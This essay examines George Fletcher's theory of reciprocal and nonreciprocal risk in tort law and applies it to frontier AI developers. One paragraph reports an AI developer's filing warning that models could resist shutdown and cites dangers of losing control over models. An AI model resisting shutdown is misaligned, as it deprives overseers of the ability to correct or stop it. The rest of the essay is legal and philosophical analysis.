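# Reciprocal and nonreciprocal risk: what competing AI developers impose on one another and on the public

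## The rule that mutual risks are fair and one-sided risks are not

Reciprocity of risk is a theory in the philosophy of law about who should bear the cost when one person's activity injures another. Two pilots flying in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, since either could fly into the other. A crash could also kill people in the houses below, who ordinarily do nothing at home that endangers an aircraft. If the two aircraft collide and one comes down on a house, do the pilots have the same claim to compensation as the family who lived there?

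To impose a risk on someone is to act in a way that raises their chance of harm. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the American law professor George Fletcher (1972) argued that people must put up with the risks they all impose on one another, but that someone harmed by a risk greater than the one they impose in return has a claim to compensation. Companies competing to build the most capable AI may impose both kinds of risk. Their rivals impose similar risks on them, but the public, meaning everyone exposed to those risks who does not develop such AI, may impose nothing comparable.

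### Negligence and strict liability

Under tort law, an injured person can sue whoever injured them, usually for money, whereas under criminal law the state prosecutes and can punish. Many tort cases involve negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message has to pay, but usually would not if they had been driving carefully. Strict liability applies regardless of care, so a company that blasts rock has to pay for its neighbour's cracked walls even if it took every sensible precaution.

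When Fletcher wrote, American courts applied strict liability to an assortment of activities, including blasting, fumigating, crop dusting, keeping wild animals and letting cattle graze on someone else's land. It bothered him that nobody had explained why these activities belonged together. They were generally reasonable, and no judge would have ordered the defendant to stop. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, singled out uncommon and "ultra-hazardous" activities for strict liability. Fletcher found no reason in it for applying strict liability to extra-hazardous activities but not to ordinarily hazardous ones.

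Fletcher's answer was to compare the risks that the two parties impose on each other. On his account, a victim has a right to compensation for injury from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one "greater in degree and different in order from" the risks that the victim imposes on the injurer. A risk is reciprocal if the two parties expose each other to roughly the same degree of danger. The "and" makes his definition of nonreciprocal risk stricter than his examples, since a reckless driver exposes other drivers to more danger of the same kind, and Fletcher counts that as nonreciprocal too. So it is safer to read him as meaning that a difference in either degree or kind is enough.

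Reciprocal risks belong to what he calls background risk, the ordinary level of danger people have to accept when they live together. If everyone drives, everyone bears the risks of ordinary driving.

The aircraft rules of the time fit this distinction well. In the version of the *Restatement* that Fletcher used, owners and pilots were strictly liable for damage on the ground, but a flyer who lost an aircraft in a mid-air collision had to show that the other side had flown or maintained its plane negligently. (The Institute had first wanted strict liability for ground damage only when the aviation risk was abnormal, but reversed itself at its next session.) So in the opening example, the family can recover however carefully both pilots flew, while each pilot can recover from the other only if the other was careless.

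### The flooded mine and the damaged dock

Fletcher developed the idea using two leading cases that seem to have little in common. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868, a landowner named Rylands had a reservoir built on his land. The water broke into an abandoned mine shaft underneath and from there flooded a working coal mine next door, whose owner sued. (The mine owner shared George Fletcher's surname by coincidence.) The engineers and contractors had failed to give the reservoir strong enough supports, but they were independent contractors, so Rylands was not legally responsible for their negligence. He had to pay for the damage even though building a reservoir was legal.

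The judges gave two reasons, and Fletcher thought neither was adequate. Blackburn, in the court below, reasoned that Rylands had brought onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escaped. But the same is true of water in a pipe, oil in a furnace tank and fire in a fireplace, and Blackburn would hardly have wanted automatic liability for all of those. Lord Cairns, in the House of Lords, called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of the land. Fletcher thought this reason was better. Rylands's use of his land was out of keeping with how people around him used theirs, and so he exposed the neighbouring miners to an unfamiliar danger that was no part of their own way of life.

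In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota case from 1910, a captain kept his ship lashed to a dock through a two-day storm because putting out to sea would have been foolhardy. The storm battered the ship against it and did $500 of damage to the dock. An earlier case had established that a captain may shelter at someone else's dock in a storm, even without the owner's consent. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that staying put was reasonable, and the case involved no escaping water or unusual use of anything. The court still made the ship's side pay because the captain had knowingly used the dock owner's property.

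Fletcher argues that in both cases the defendant exposed the plaintiff to a danger of a different order from any the plaintiff posed in return. He then changes the facts to remove that difference. Suppose Rylands had built his reservoir in textile country, among other people's mills, dams and reservoirs, or two sailors had tied their ships to the same buoy in rough weather. Each landowner could then flood the other, and each ship could scrape the other. Fletcher thinks both cases should then be decided the opposite way, leaving the victim to bear the loss. Strict liability would achieve little here, because each reservoir owner would exchange the risk of being flooded by his neighbour for the risk of having to pay for flooding him.

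These variations are thought experiments, not court decisions, so their support for the theory depends on whether the reader shares Fletcher's sense of the fair result. The dock case also has a weakness, which he admits in a footnote. Shipowners and dock owners do business with each other, and could presumably settle the price of storm damage in advance through mooring charges. Fletcher avoids this problem by assuming that the shipowner never has to bargain with dock owners. Without that assumption, I would not rely much on the dock case. The flooded mine case does not need it.

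### One principle for three kinds of tort

Liability for animals follows the same pattern. People are strictly liable for damage done by wild animals they keep, but not for damage done by household pets. Fletcher argues that most people have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbours, and that as a class these risks offset each other. A person who brings an unruly horse into the city imposes more risk on his neighbours than they impose on him, so it seems fair to make him pay for the damage.

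Fletcher's larger claim is that the same comparison explains negligence and battery, which lawyers usually treat as separate from strict liability. Drivers endanger one another, as ballplayers do, and the ordinary risks of the activity offset each other, so a driver cannot recover from another merely because the two collided. But a driver who runs red lights adds danger that the others do not add in return, and for Fletcher negligence is this excess risk. It differs from strict liability only in that he compares risks among drivers rather than across the community at large. He explains contributory negligence, the rule by which a careless victim recovered nothing, in the same way. If the victim's carelessness also endangered the defendant, both had imposed excess risk and the risks were reciprocal again.

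Battery is the tort of deliberately striking someone. Fletcher's example is a landlord who lunged at a woman and her husband with a pair of pliers. Such an attack suddenly exposes a particular person to a risk far greater than any they pose in return. Fletcher thinks this helps explain why courts stopped requiring proof of malice, since the victim loses security whatever the attacker felt. The account seems less natural here than for reservoirs. Most people would object to the landlord's lunge because he meant it, without first comparing it to the risks the couple posed to him.

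Fletcher bases all three kinds of tort on one principle, modelled on John Rawls's principle of equal liberty, that everyone has a right to "the maximum amount of security compatible with a like security for everyone else." A person whose neighbours impose on him only the risks he imposes on them is as secure as they are, and he bears the loss if he is harmed. A person under a flight path has less than an equal share of security, and compensation makes up for the difference. Fletcher does not conclude that the flights should stop, and he allows that some injurers have an excuse for not paying, such as compulsion, even when the victim has a valid claim.

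### Reciprocity against reasonableness

Fletcher calls this way of deciding cases the paradigm of reciprocity. He contrasts it with the paradigm of reasonableness, under which a judge asks whether the benefits of the risk to society outweigh the harms. If they do, the victim bears the loss, and if not, the injurer pays. Looking back on the article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) described the first paradigm as Kantian, because judges attend only to the rights of the two parties, and the second as utilitarian.

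Fletcher places the shift from one to the other in the mid-nineteenth century. The pivotal case was *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), in which a man trying to separate two fighting dogs with a stick hit a bystander in the eye. The Massachusetts court required the injured man to prove a lack of ordinary care. Later courts extended this requirement to cases against people who created risks knowingly, such as a streetcar operator who knew the cars occasionally jumped the tracks, or a company that floated logs downriver knowing a flood might ruin crops. If the activity was useful enough, the injured person got nothing. Fletcher wondered why the lumber industry should prosper at the expense of innocent victims.

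The best-known version of the reasonableness test is the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the resulting loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

or in words, if the precaution costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

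Suppose a reservoir like Rylands's has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of bursting and doing $1 million of damage to the mine next door. The expected harm, P × L, is therefore $1,000 a year. A lining that would prevent a burst costs $5,000 a year. Under the Hand formula, the owner may leave the lining out because it costs more than the expected harm. If the reservoir then bursts, he was not negligent, and the mine owner bears the whole $1 million loss. Under the paradigm of reciprocity, the reservoir owner pays the $1 million whatever the lining costs, because the mine poses no comparable risk to the reservoir.

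The two tests agree on some variations of the example and disagree on others:

| Situation | Who bears the loss under the Hand formula | Who bears the loss under reciprocity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reservoir beside a mine, lining costs $5,000 | Mine owner | Reservoir owner |
| Reservoir beside a mine, lining costs $500 | Reservoir owner | Reservoir owner |
| Two identical unlined reservoirs, lining costs $5,000 | Owner of the flooded land | Owner of the flooded land |
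| Two identical unlined reservoirs, lining costs $500 | Owner of the burst reservoir | Owner of the flooded land |

The last row follows from Fletcher's remark that careless drivers may impose reciprocal risks on other careless drivers. This result is awkward for him, because two neighbours who both skip a cheap precaution then have no claim against each other.

In the first row, the choice of rule need not change what the owner builds. Even if he has to pay for every flood, he expects to pay $1,000 a year, which is cheaper than a $5,000 lining. The mine is in the same danger under either rule, and the rules differ only in who pays for a flood.

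Fletcher thought the paradigms diverged mainly in cases like this, where a useful activity endangers people who impose no such risk in return. His examples included driving, flights over houses, air pollution, oil spills and sonic booms. He thought American courts still mostly followed reasonableness, though he found some signs of reciprocity. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), for instance, New York's highest court treated a cement company's liability for air pollution as a matter of the parties' rights rather than the general welfare. But the judges also considered the economic effect of closing the factory when deciding whether to order it to stop polluting.

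Training the most capable general AI models may be another activity of this type. The companies that do this, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have described the dangers in some detail. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, a level of capability it labels Critical. In November it gave the same rating to two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to the safety report quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes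 relative to people. Anthropic told prospective investors in October that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could resist shutdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list many risks in such filings, so the phrase is weaker evidence than it sounds, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also discusses dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model under his own name in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of these dangers depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

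## How to tell whether two risks are reciprocal

Whether two risks are reciprocal depends on how large they are, what kind of harm they could cause, and who imposes them on whom.

Suppose a nurse and a teacher drive the same road to work every morning, in similar cars and with ordinary care. Each exposes the other to about the same risk of injury, so their risks are reciprocal. On Fletcher's account, if they collide and neither was careless, neither has a claim against the other.

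If the nurse starts driving drunk, she threatens the teacher with more of the same kind of harm as before, and he now has a claim if she hits him. In a second case, she is sober but carries a cylinder of chlorine gas in the boot. It leaks so rarely, and she drives so carefully because of it, that the total harm he can expect from her is the same as on the first morning. Only the kind of harm is different, since he threatens her with a collision and she threatens him with poisoning. Fletcher explained the flooded mine by a difference in kind, and if that is enough on its own, the teacher has a claim when the gas escapes. In a third case, she is sober, carries no chlorine, and hits a man walking along the verge. She is driving exactly as she did on the first morning, but the pedestrian poses almost no danger to her. Fletcher writes that motoring as a whole imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians.

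The verdict on chlorine is the least certain of these. Read literally, Fletcher's definition requires a nonreciprocal risk to be greater as well as different, and some readers will think that risks with equal expected harm should count as reciprocal.

A nonreciprocal risk is also different from a one-sided accident. If the teacher is waiting at a red light when the nurse runs into him, he does nothing to cause the crash. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, points out that a large share of accidents are one-sided in this sense. Reciprocity depends on the risks that people's activities create, and drivers as a class impose similar risks on each other even when only one of them is moving when they collide.

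### Groups within groups

Fletcher compares risks within what he calls communities of risk, which can be nested. Keeping pets is reciprocal across a whole town, while driving is reciprocal only among people who drive normally. He says negligent driving might be reciprocal among the still narrower community of negligent drivers. In every such community, he holds, the person who causes damage should not have to pay for it.

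The example of negligent drivers seems to imply that a drunk driver could escape liability by pointing to other drunk drivers, since they are all about equally dangerous to one another. Any group of reckless people could avoid liability in the same way, and a defendant could always describe the group narrowly enough to make his own behaviour look normal.

The victim must also belong to the group whose risks are being compared. Suppose two drunk drivers, a sober driver and a pedestrian share a road at night. If the drunk drivers hit each other, neither has a claim. If one of them hits the sober driver, the drunk driver's risk should be compared with the risk that drivers generally impose. It is excessive by that standard, so the sober driver has a claim. If one of them hits the pedestrian, the comparison is with everyone in the town, and the pedestrian has a claim too. The defendant cannot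 choose the group because the victim's own behaviour determines it. The risks that drunk drivers or AI developers impose on one another therefore determine only their claims against each other.

Even inside the group, the risks have to be roughly equal. American courts sometimes let a careless victim recover damages if the other party had the last clear chance to avoid the accident, as in a 1951 California case between a motorist and a negligent motor scooter rider. Fletcher suggests that the motorist in such cases may impose a nonreciprocal risk even on people who are careless themselves.

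A group's ordinary level of risk can also rise. In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003), the law professor Heidi Hurd argues that Fletcher's theory is incoherent. She notes that speeding on California freeways may be so common that the risks are symmetrical. Speeding would then not be negligent on Fletcher's account, even if its benefits do not outweigh the danger. A driver who keeps to the limit would still have a claim against a speeder, but if everyone speeds, nobody on the freeway has a claim, however many of them die. Risks can therefore be reciprocal even when everyone is very unsafe.

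Fletcher mentions two further puzzles in a footnote. In one, a motorist runs down a pedestrian who is walking to his own parked car. At that moment the pedestrian endangers nobody, but ten minutes later he would have been imposing the same risk as the motorist. In the other, an ambulance speeding to rescue one injured pedestrian hits another. Pedestrians as a class may want ambulances to speed, but the pedestrian who was hit was only harmed by it. Fletcher says both puzzles need more thought, though he points to the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who treated risks at different times as offsetting. He also concedes that communities in modern life rarely have the clear membership his account needs, and thinks this may partly explain why judges prefer to ask whether a risk was reasonable.

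### How many people, and which risks

Near the end of his article, Fletcher asks whether the whole community or only half of it must engage in crop dusting before the risk becomes reciprocal.

Reciprocity assumes that one risk can offset another of the same kind, so who takes part depends on which risks are of the same kind. Fletcher is tempted by the idea of comparing people directly, without counting how many take part. A farmer who dusts crops would then have no claim against a neighbour who also does it, while a farmer who never does it would have a claim against both. But Fletcher thinks this gains less than it seems to, because one must still decide which risks are of the same kind. A household without a dog may have a cat, a barbecue or a child with a baseball bat. The household is taking part if those count as the same kind of risk as a dog; otherwise it has a claim against every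 dog owner in the street.

Fletcher has no rule for how abstractly to describe two risks when comparing them. He calls the right level of abstraction "patently a matter of judgment" and accepts that the judgment relies on metaphors and images. He says that the risk from a dog offsets the risk from a cat, but he is less sure about a car and a bicycle, or about one man who plays baseball in the street and another who hunts quail in the woods behind his house. Someone could argue that baseballs, arrows and bullets all create the same kind of risk because they are objects flying through the air.

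### Hurd's objection

Hurd is puzzled that Fletcher could write this and keep the theory. She thinks the problem goes deeper than borderline cases, because there is no definite risk that one person imposes on another until someone makes several choices that the theory doesn't settle.

She begins by defining a risk as an estimate based on a particular body of knowledge. If the laws of physics determine everything that happens, at least for things as large as people and bullets, then the real probability that a bullet would hit someone's head was zero if it missed by an inch and one if it hit. People talk about risks only because they don't know which of the two they are facing, so people who know different things will give different estimates for the same bullet.

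A judge comparing two risks must decide whose knowledge to use in estimating them. An all-knowing observer would see only certainties and would have no risks to compare. Judging each party by what that party knew gives two figures that can't be compared, while judging both by what one of them knew favours that party for no reason. The remaining option is an imaginary neutral observer who knows more than the parties but less than everything. Hurd asks why it should matter morally that a risk looked excessive to such an observer, when neither party had that observer's knowledge.

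She accepts that some probabilities are as objective as any other scientific finding, such as a 10% chance of rain on days with a certain type of cloud. But Fletcher needs more than isolated figures, because he has to compare everything each party might do to the other. Suppose a man owns a pit bull and his neighbour's only pets are goldfish. The neighbour may also have a tractor that can roll, a pond that can flood and a store of poison. A judge would have to add up all of these risks before deciding which of the two endangers the other more.

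To add the risks up, the judge has to sort them into types. He could compare the chances of a rottweiler bite, a dog bite, an animal bite, a wound from something sharp, or physical harm in general. Hurd imagines one neighbour who keeps an ocelot, which tends to pounce from high places, and another who hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Both impose "risks from above", and so do golfers and people who keep pigeons. Any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so Hurd sees no principled way to choose the types. A judge could use whatever categories someone has collected data on, but then the verdict would depend on which data happened to be collected.

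### Adding up the expected harm

Hurd's point about knowledge applies to far more than reciprocity, including the Hand formula and every insurance premium, which also use probabilities. If risks depended too much on someone's standpoint to be compared, courts could not weigh them in negligence cases either. Her moral question is harder to dismiss, but it is strongest against a theory of blame. Fletcher's comparison determines who has a claim to compensation, and he deals separately with defendants who could not have known of the danger.

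Her point about types is stronger. One reply is to drop the types and compare the total harm that each party can expect from the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the yearly chances of each injury that one person might cause another, and L₁, L₂ and so on are the resulting losses, then

expected harm = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

If a rottweiler has a 1 in 100 chance of biting the neighbour in a given year, and the average bite costs him $5,000, the expected harm is $50. Counting hand and face bites separately doesn't change that total. A 1 in 200 chance of a $2,000 bite on the hand contributes $10, and a 1 in 200 chance of an $8,000 bite on the face contributes $40. The expected harm from the dog also stays the same if a judge uses a broader category, such as wounds from something sharp.

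Comparing expected harm also deals with one of Hurd's objections. She argues that a theory ought to be abandoned if it lumps together a contract killer with a machine gun, an archer hunting deer and a child throwing a frisbee because all three send objects through the air. The killer's expected harm is vastly greater than the child's, so this method distinguishes them even if they share a category.

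The probabilities still depend on which type the judge assigns. Suppose that 1 in 100 rottweilers bites a neighbour each year, but only 1 in 1,000 dogs does, and that a bite causes $5,000 of harm. The expected harm is $50 if the judge treats the animal as a rottweiler and $5 if he treats it as a dog. He could use the narrowest group for which good figures exist, as an insurer might, but Hurd objects to relying on whatever data are available. So the reply answers only part of her objection.

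It also leaves no room for differences in kind. The nurse with the chlorine cylinder and the teacher count as reciprocal because the total is the same. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, the economist and law professor Steven Shavell (2018) notes that no amount of money could make the victim of a bad enough injury whole, and that money presumably cannot make up for death. This is one reason to resist that result. Shavell's purpose is to show that people have good reason to protect themselves from serious injury whatever the liability rule, but his point also suggests a crude but principled way to sort risks without relying on how similar they look, which is to group together losses that can offset each other over time. Two neighbours who flood each other's cellars in alternate years end up roughly even, but if one of them is killed in the first year,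 nothing that happens later evens it out.

### Activities, benefits and common usage

Gregory Keating (2001) sees tort law as mainly a way to share the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly, and concludes that strict liability is preferable to negligence, other things being equal. Simons credits him with the important point that strict liability concerns activities and not isolated acts. This helps a little with Hurd's problem, since a court can compare blasting with living in a house without considering the lighting of a particular fuse. But the court still has to decide whether the nurse's activity is driving or transporting chlorine.

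Keating also emphasises who profits from the risk, but Simons shows that benefits are no easier to classify than risks. If blasting makes buildings cheaper, perhaps everyone benefits from it, including a family whose walls it cracks.

American law has a simpler test. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the latest version of the summary that Fletcher criticised, applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it "is not one of common usage." A comment in the 2005 draft, which Simons quotes, explains the second condition by reciprocity. When a large fraction of the community drives, many people impose the risks on each other, so they do not need strict liability.

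A court can apply this test without comparing the risk from a pit bull with the risk from a pond, which avoids much of Hurd's objection. But a common activity need not be reciprocal. Shavell explains that an activity can count as common even if only one company carries it out, as long as it is pervasive. A gas company's pipes may run under every street in a town, but the residents don't impose a similar risk on the company. Courts have also classed fireworks displays, the transport of hazardous substances and the operation of a dam as common. They have classed pesticide spraying as common in some cases and not in others.

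By Fletcher's standards, the test also gives the wrong answer for the family under a flight path. According to Simons, the *Restatement*'s reporters concede that flying meets neither condition of section 20 and leave open whether airlines should be strictly liable for damage on the ground.

Shavell reports that vehicle accidents in the United States killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in 2015 and injured about 115,000 more. Because driving is common, generally only negligent drivers are liable to these victims under American law. In France and Germany, drivers are usually strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists who were not at fault. Shavell found no country other than the United States that appears to restrict strict liability to uncommon activities.

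Shavell would stop restricting strict liability to uncommon activities. He argues that the number of other companies that blast should not affect whether a blasting company is strictly liable, because its decision to train its staff properly does not depend on that number. He says the same of any other goal, including fairness, that depends only on the company and the people it endangers. Shavell also rejects Fletcher's theory, but this argument does not count against it, because Fletcher can agree that the number of other companies is irrelevant and still ask whether the person whose walls cracked does any blasting. Shavell does not propose strict liability for collisions between drivers, partly because both vehicles are often damaged.

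### Clear cases and disputed ones

Many verdicts stay the same however a judge classifies the risks, so Hurd's objection is not fatal. When both parties do the same thing in the same way, a new classification changes the figures for both parties together. When one party imposes almost no risk on the other, the gap between them may be larger than any difference the classification could make. The figures below are invented but consistent with the rottweiler example. They show the harm each party can expect from the other in a year.

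| The two parties | Harm expected from the first | Harm expected from the second | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse and teacher driving to work | $10 using figures for all drivers, $4 using figures for careful drivers | The same as the nurse's on either set of figures | Reciprocal |
| Blasting company and the family next door | $300 using figures for all blasting, $3,000 using figures for blasting in towns | Less than $1 | Nonreciprocal |
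| Rottweiler owner and a neighbour with a pond and a tractor | $5 using figures for dogs, $50 using figures for rottweilers | $20 | Depends on the figures |

Better data might settle the dispute over the rottweiler, but not the one over the chlorine, where the risks are equal in size and people disagree about whether the kind of harm matters. A car is far more dangerous to a cyclist than a bicycle is to a driver, so the risk during any one journey is clearly nonreciprocal. But if the cyclist also drives the same roads every weekend, the two may endanger each other almost equally over a year. Fletcher left open how long a period to count, so better data would not settle every case of this kind either.

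## Why mutual imposition might make a risk fair

Suppose the nurse and the teacher collide while driving to work. Neither was careless, but the teacher breaks his leg and the nurse is unhurt. Their risks were reciprocal, so on Fletcher's account he has no claim against her. Equal security explains why he has no complaint about the risk, but it isn't obvious that he should bear the whole loss just because he might have injured her instead. Some writers sympathetic to the rule hold that the teacher gave up part of his claim by driving, others that all drivers gain by letting one another drive, and others that a shared limit on risk leaves everyone equally free. These reasons support the same verdict here but conflict in other cases.

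### Waiver

Fletcher suggests that courts can attribute the loss of a claim to the victim's own "waiver of a degree of security" in favour of a riskier activity. Hurd takes him to mean that people who are as likely to injure others as to be injured by them cannot complain when they are the ones injured. By driving, the teacher gives up some security against other drivers, but only as much as he takes from them, so he keeps his claim against a drunk driver. A pedestrian gives up almost no security, because walking puts drivers at almost no risk.

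People normally waive a claim only if they know what they are giving up and could have kept it. Suppose two neighbours each have a tree that is rotten inside and could fall on the other's house, but neither knows it. Because the risks are equal, reciprocity leaves each neighbour to bear his own loss, even though neither chose to give up a claim. Or suppose the teacher drives because there is no bus and he would otherwise lose his job. He could announce that he is keeping all his claims against other drivers. If the announcement works, anyone can escape the rule by making one. If it doesn't, he loses his claims whether he waives them or not, so the rule must be justified by something other than a waiver.

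The argument might rest on consistency, since the teacher would be unfair to demand payment for a risk that he imposes on others for free. But he could consistently favour a rule that makes all drivers pay for the harm they cause. Papayannis (2025), in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice*, mentions that Argentina and Spain apply strict liability to car accidents. A rule that makes every driver pay is as mutual as one that makes no careful driver pay, so neither waiver nor consistency is enough to choose between them.

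### Mutual advantage

Another defence is that people do better by accepting some risk from one another than by forbidding it. In *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), Charles Fried described the risks that people impose on each other as a shared pool. Fletcher cited Fried's view of offsetting risks. Keating's *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (1997) groups the two together because both relied on ideals of equal freedom and mutual benefit, though Fried applied them only to negligence.

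The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes the condition that a person's exposure to a risk must be part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A factory that enriches a town but poisons one street fails this condition if the people on that street lose more than they gain, however large the total benefit.

Reciprocity doesn't guarantee that anyone gains. Suppose two people take up the same activity. Let b be what it is worth to each of them in a year, and h the harm that each can expect from the other. Their risks are reciprocal whatever the size of h, because h is the same in both directions. But compared with a world in which neither takes it up, each of them is better off only if

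b > h

Keating (2025) makes the same point about driving in *Reasonableness and Risk*, where he argues that the ordinary risks of driving stay reciprocal however high the speed limit is. He thinks reciprocal risks are fair between people in an important way, but must also be worth running.

He adds that there are two ways to restore reciprocity after someone imposes a one-sided risk. In the flooded mine case, the court made the reservoir owner pay. In *Losee v. Buchanan*, a New York case from 1873, the court required proof of negligence, reasoning in part that the victim was free to impose similar risks on others without paying for accidents that were nobody's fault. Keating observes that this second approach encourages people to "level up". If the mine owner cannot recover damages for the flood, he may build a reservoir of his own, which makes the risks equal again but leaves both owners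 in more danger than before.

Mutual advantage also leaves open who should pay when an accident happens. Keating argues that the cost of accidents characteristic of a business should fall on the people who benefit from it, which for a dangerous product includes its manufacturers, distributors and customers. Fletcher had rejected this kind of loss spreading because he saw it as a matter of distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares benefits and burdens, rather than corrective justice, which concerns what one person owes another for an injury. Keating replies that the business owes the money because of what it has done, not because it is rich. According to the summary in Zipursky's *Rawls in Tort Theory* (2004), Keating also argues that fairness requires everyone who benefited from a risk to share the cost of an injury, even if another arrangement would be more efficient, because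 chance decides who gets hurt and the injury can devastate that person.

Suppose a rescue helicopter serves a mountain town of 2,000 households. On average it crashes into a house once every 20 years and does $400,000 of damage. The expected harm to each household is therefore

$400,000 ÷ (20 × 2,000) = $10 a year

If each household values the rescue service at $200 a year, they all gain from it. But when the helicopter crashes, one household loses $400,000. Under Keating's principle, the service pays that household and can cover the cost by charging every household $10 a year. The argument is weaker for two private drivers, who have no customers to spread the loss across, though insurance can do something similar.

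Keating and Fletcher both start from fairness, but Keating treats a benefit to everyone as a reason to divide the loss rather than leave it with the victim. Mutual advantage may therefore justify running a risk without justifying Fletcher's rule about who bears the loss.

### Equal freedom and domination

Arthur Ripstein defends a freedom-based version of reciprocity in *Equality, Responsibility, and the Law* (1999). According to Zipursky, he thinks tort law helps mark out an area in which each person can pursue their own idea of a good life. On this view, people owe each other reciprocal care. They can count on having a claim if someone else's failure to take that care injures them, and on not having to pay for what was not their own doing.

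Ripstein compares standards of care, while Fletcher compares amounts of risk. If a careful pilot crashes into a house, Fletcher gives the family a claim. Ripstein, as Zipursky presents him, thinks liability for acts that are not wrongful restricts liberty too much. On that view, the family would have a claim only if flying over the house was itself a failure of reciprocal care.

His standard also does not depend on what particular people want. A reasonable person looks after other people's well-being but does not have to cater to unusual preferences. Someone who is terrified of small, harmless dogs could not insist that the neighbours give theirs up, and a neighbour who is unusually fond of speed would not be entitled to drive fast past everyone else. This gives equal freedom a definite content, but that content comes mostly from a view about which interests matter and very little from counting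 the risks on each side.

A more direct challenge comes from a different idea of freedom. In republican political theory (unrelated to the American party), people are free only if they are not at someone else's mercy. An enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Philosophers call this domination. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) follows Philip Pettit in defining it as being subject to a power to interfere that one does not control and that its holder can use at will and with impunity.

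Maheshwari and Nyholm give the example of Google's trial of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona. In 2018 some residents slashed the cars' tyres, threw rocks at them and waved guns. A father whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit said he did not want to be the cars' "real-world mistake", and his wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of a test. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the companies and the state made decisions about residents' safety without giving them a say. On this view, the companies' unchecked power over the family's safety was objectionable even though the cars never injured them.

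If control is what matters, mutual imposition cannot make a risk fair by itself. Maheshwari and Nyholm consider two drunk drivers who endanger each other equally. They conclude that each dominates the other, because each takes the other's life into his hands at will. Their definition of domination makes this conclusion less obvious, because a drunk driver can go to prison and so does not act with complete impunity. They treat domination as a matter of degree, which helps, but it also implies that two drunk drivers dominate each other less where there are traffic police than where there are none.

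Sober drivers can kill each other too. On the domination account, their power over one another is presumably acceptable because traffic law restrains it, everyone is subject to that law, and citizens have some say in it. The equality of their risks is secondary. An airline that strictly obeys safety rules made by the people living under its flight paths might dominate nobody, even though those people pose no risk to it in return.

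### Where the reasons conflict

The rescue helicopter imposes a one-sided risk on people who benefit from it. The family whose house it hits has not endangered the helicopter, so on the waiver view they have not waived their claim. Mutual advantage supports the flights, and Keating would also require the service to pay. He similarly allows emergency vehicles to impose unusually large risks on others because their journeys serve especially important ends.

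On the domination account, the verdict depends on who controls the helicopter. If the town can change the routes or end the service, the operator does not dominate the households. If a company flies wherever it likes and is accountable to no one, it does, and Maheshwari and Nyholm hold that establishing a dominating relationship is likely to make a risk impermissible regardless of its benefits. Their claim concerns whether the company may fly at all, while waiver and Keating's principle concern who pays after a crash.

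The opposite case is a mutual risk that benefits neither side. Suppose two neighbours each keep an aggressive guard dog. A dog is worth $30 a year to its owner after feeding it, and the neighbour can expect $50 a year of harm from it. These are the outcomes for each neighbour if nobody pays for bites:

| | Neighbour has a dog | Neighbour has no dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You have a dog | You lose $20 | You gain $30 |
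| You have no dog | You lose $50 | You gain and lose nothing |

You are $30 better off with a dog, whatever the neighbour does. So you both get one, and you both lose $20 a year compared with having no dogs. On the waiver view, neither of you has a claim even so, since you both chose to keep dogs. The arrangement fails Hansson's condition because it works to nobody's advantage. It is also objectionable on the domination account if neither of you can do anything about the other's dog.

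The example also weakens Fletcher's argument that strict liability achieves little between people who impose equal risks. The argument holds if both carry on as before. But if each neighbour has to pay for their own dog's bites, keeping a dog brings its owner $30 and costs $50, whatever the other neighbour does, so both would give up their dogs. Denying compensation because the risks are mutual removes this reason to give them up, at least when money can make up for the harm.

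### Slavny's case against the rule

The philosopher Adam Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a better foundation for Fletcher's rule. He considers fairness, standing and causation, and finds no compelling rationale in any of them. He argues that two other considerations override nonreciprocity when they conflict with it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the activity are distributed.

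Slavny developed both ideas in his book *Wrongs, Harms, and Compensation* (2023). According to Fornaroli's review, *Making Up for What?*, the Benefit Principle assigns the cost of compensation to people in proportion to what they gain from the risky activity. The Avoidance Principle assigns it to whoever could have avoided the risk at less cost. Economists favour a similar rule because it encourages people to prevent accidents cheaply, but Slavny defends his as fair, because someone who disregards a risk they could have avoided at reasonable cost should bear the consequences.

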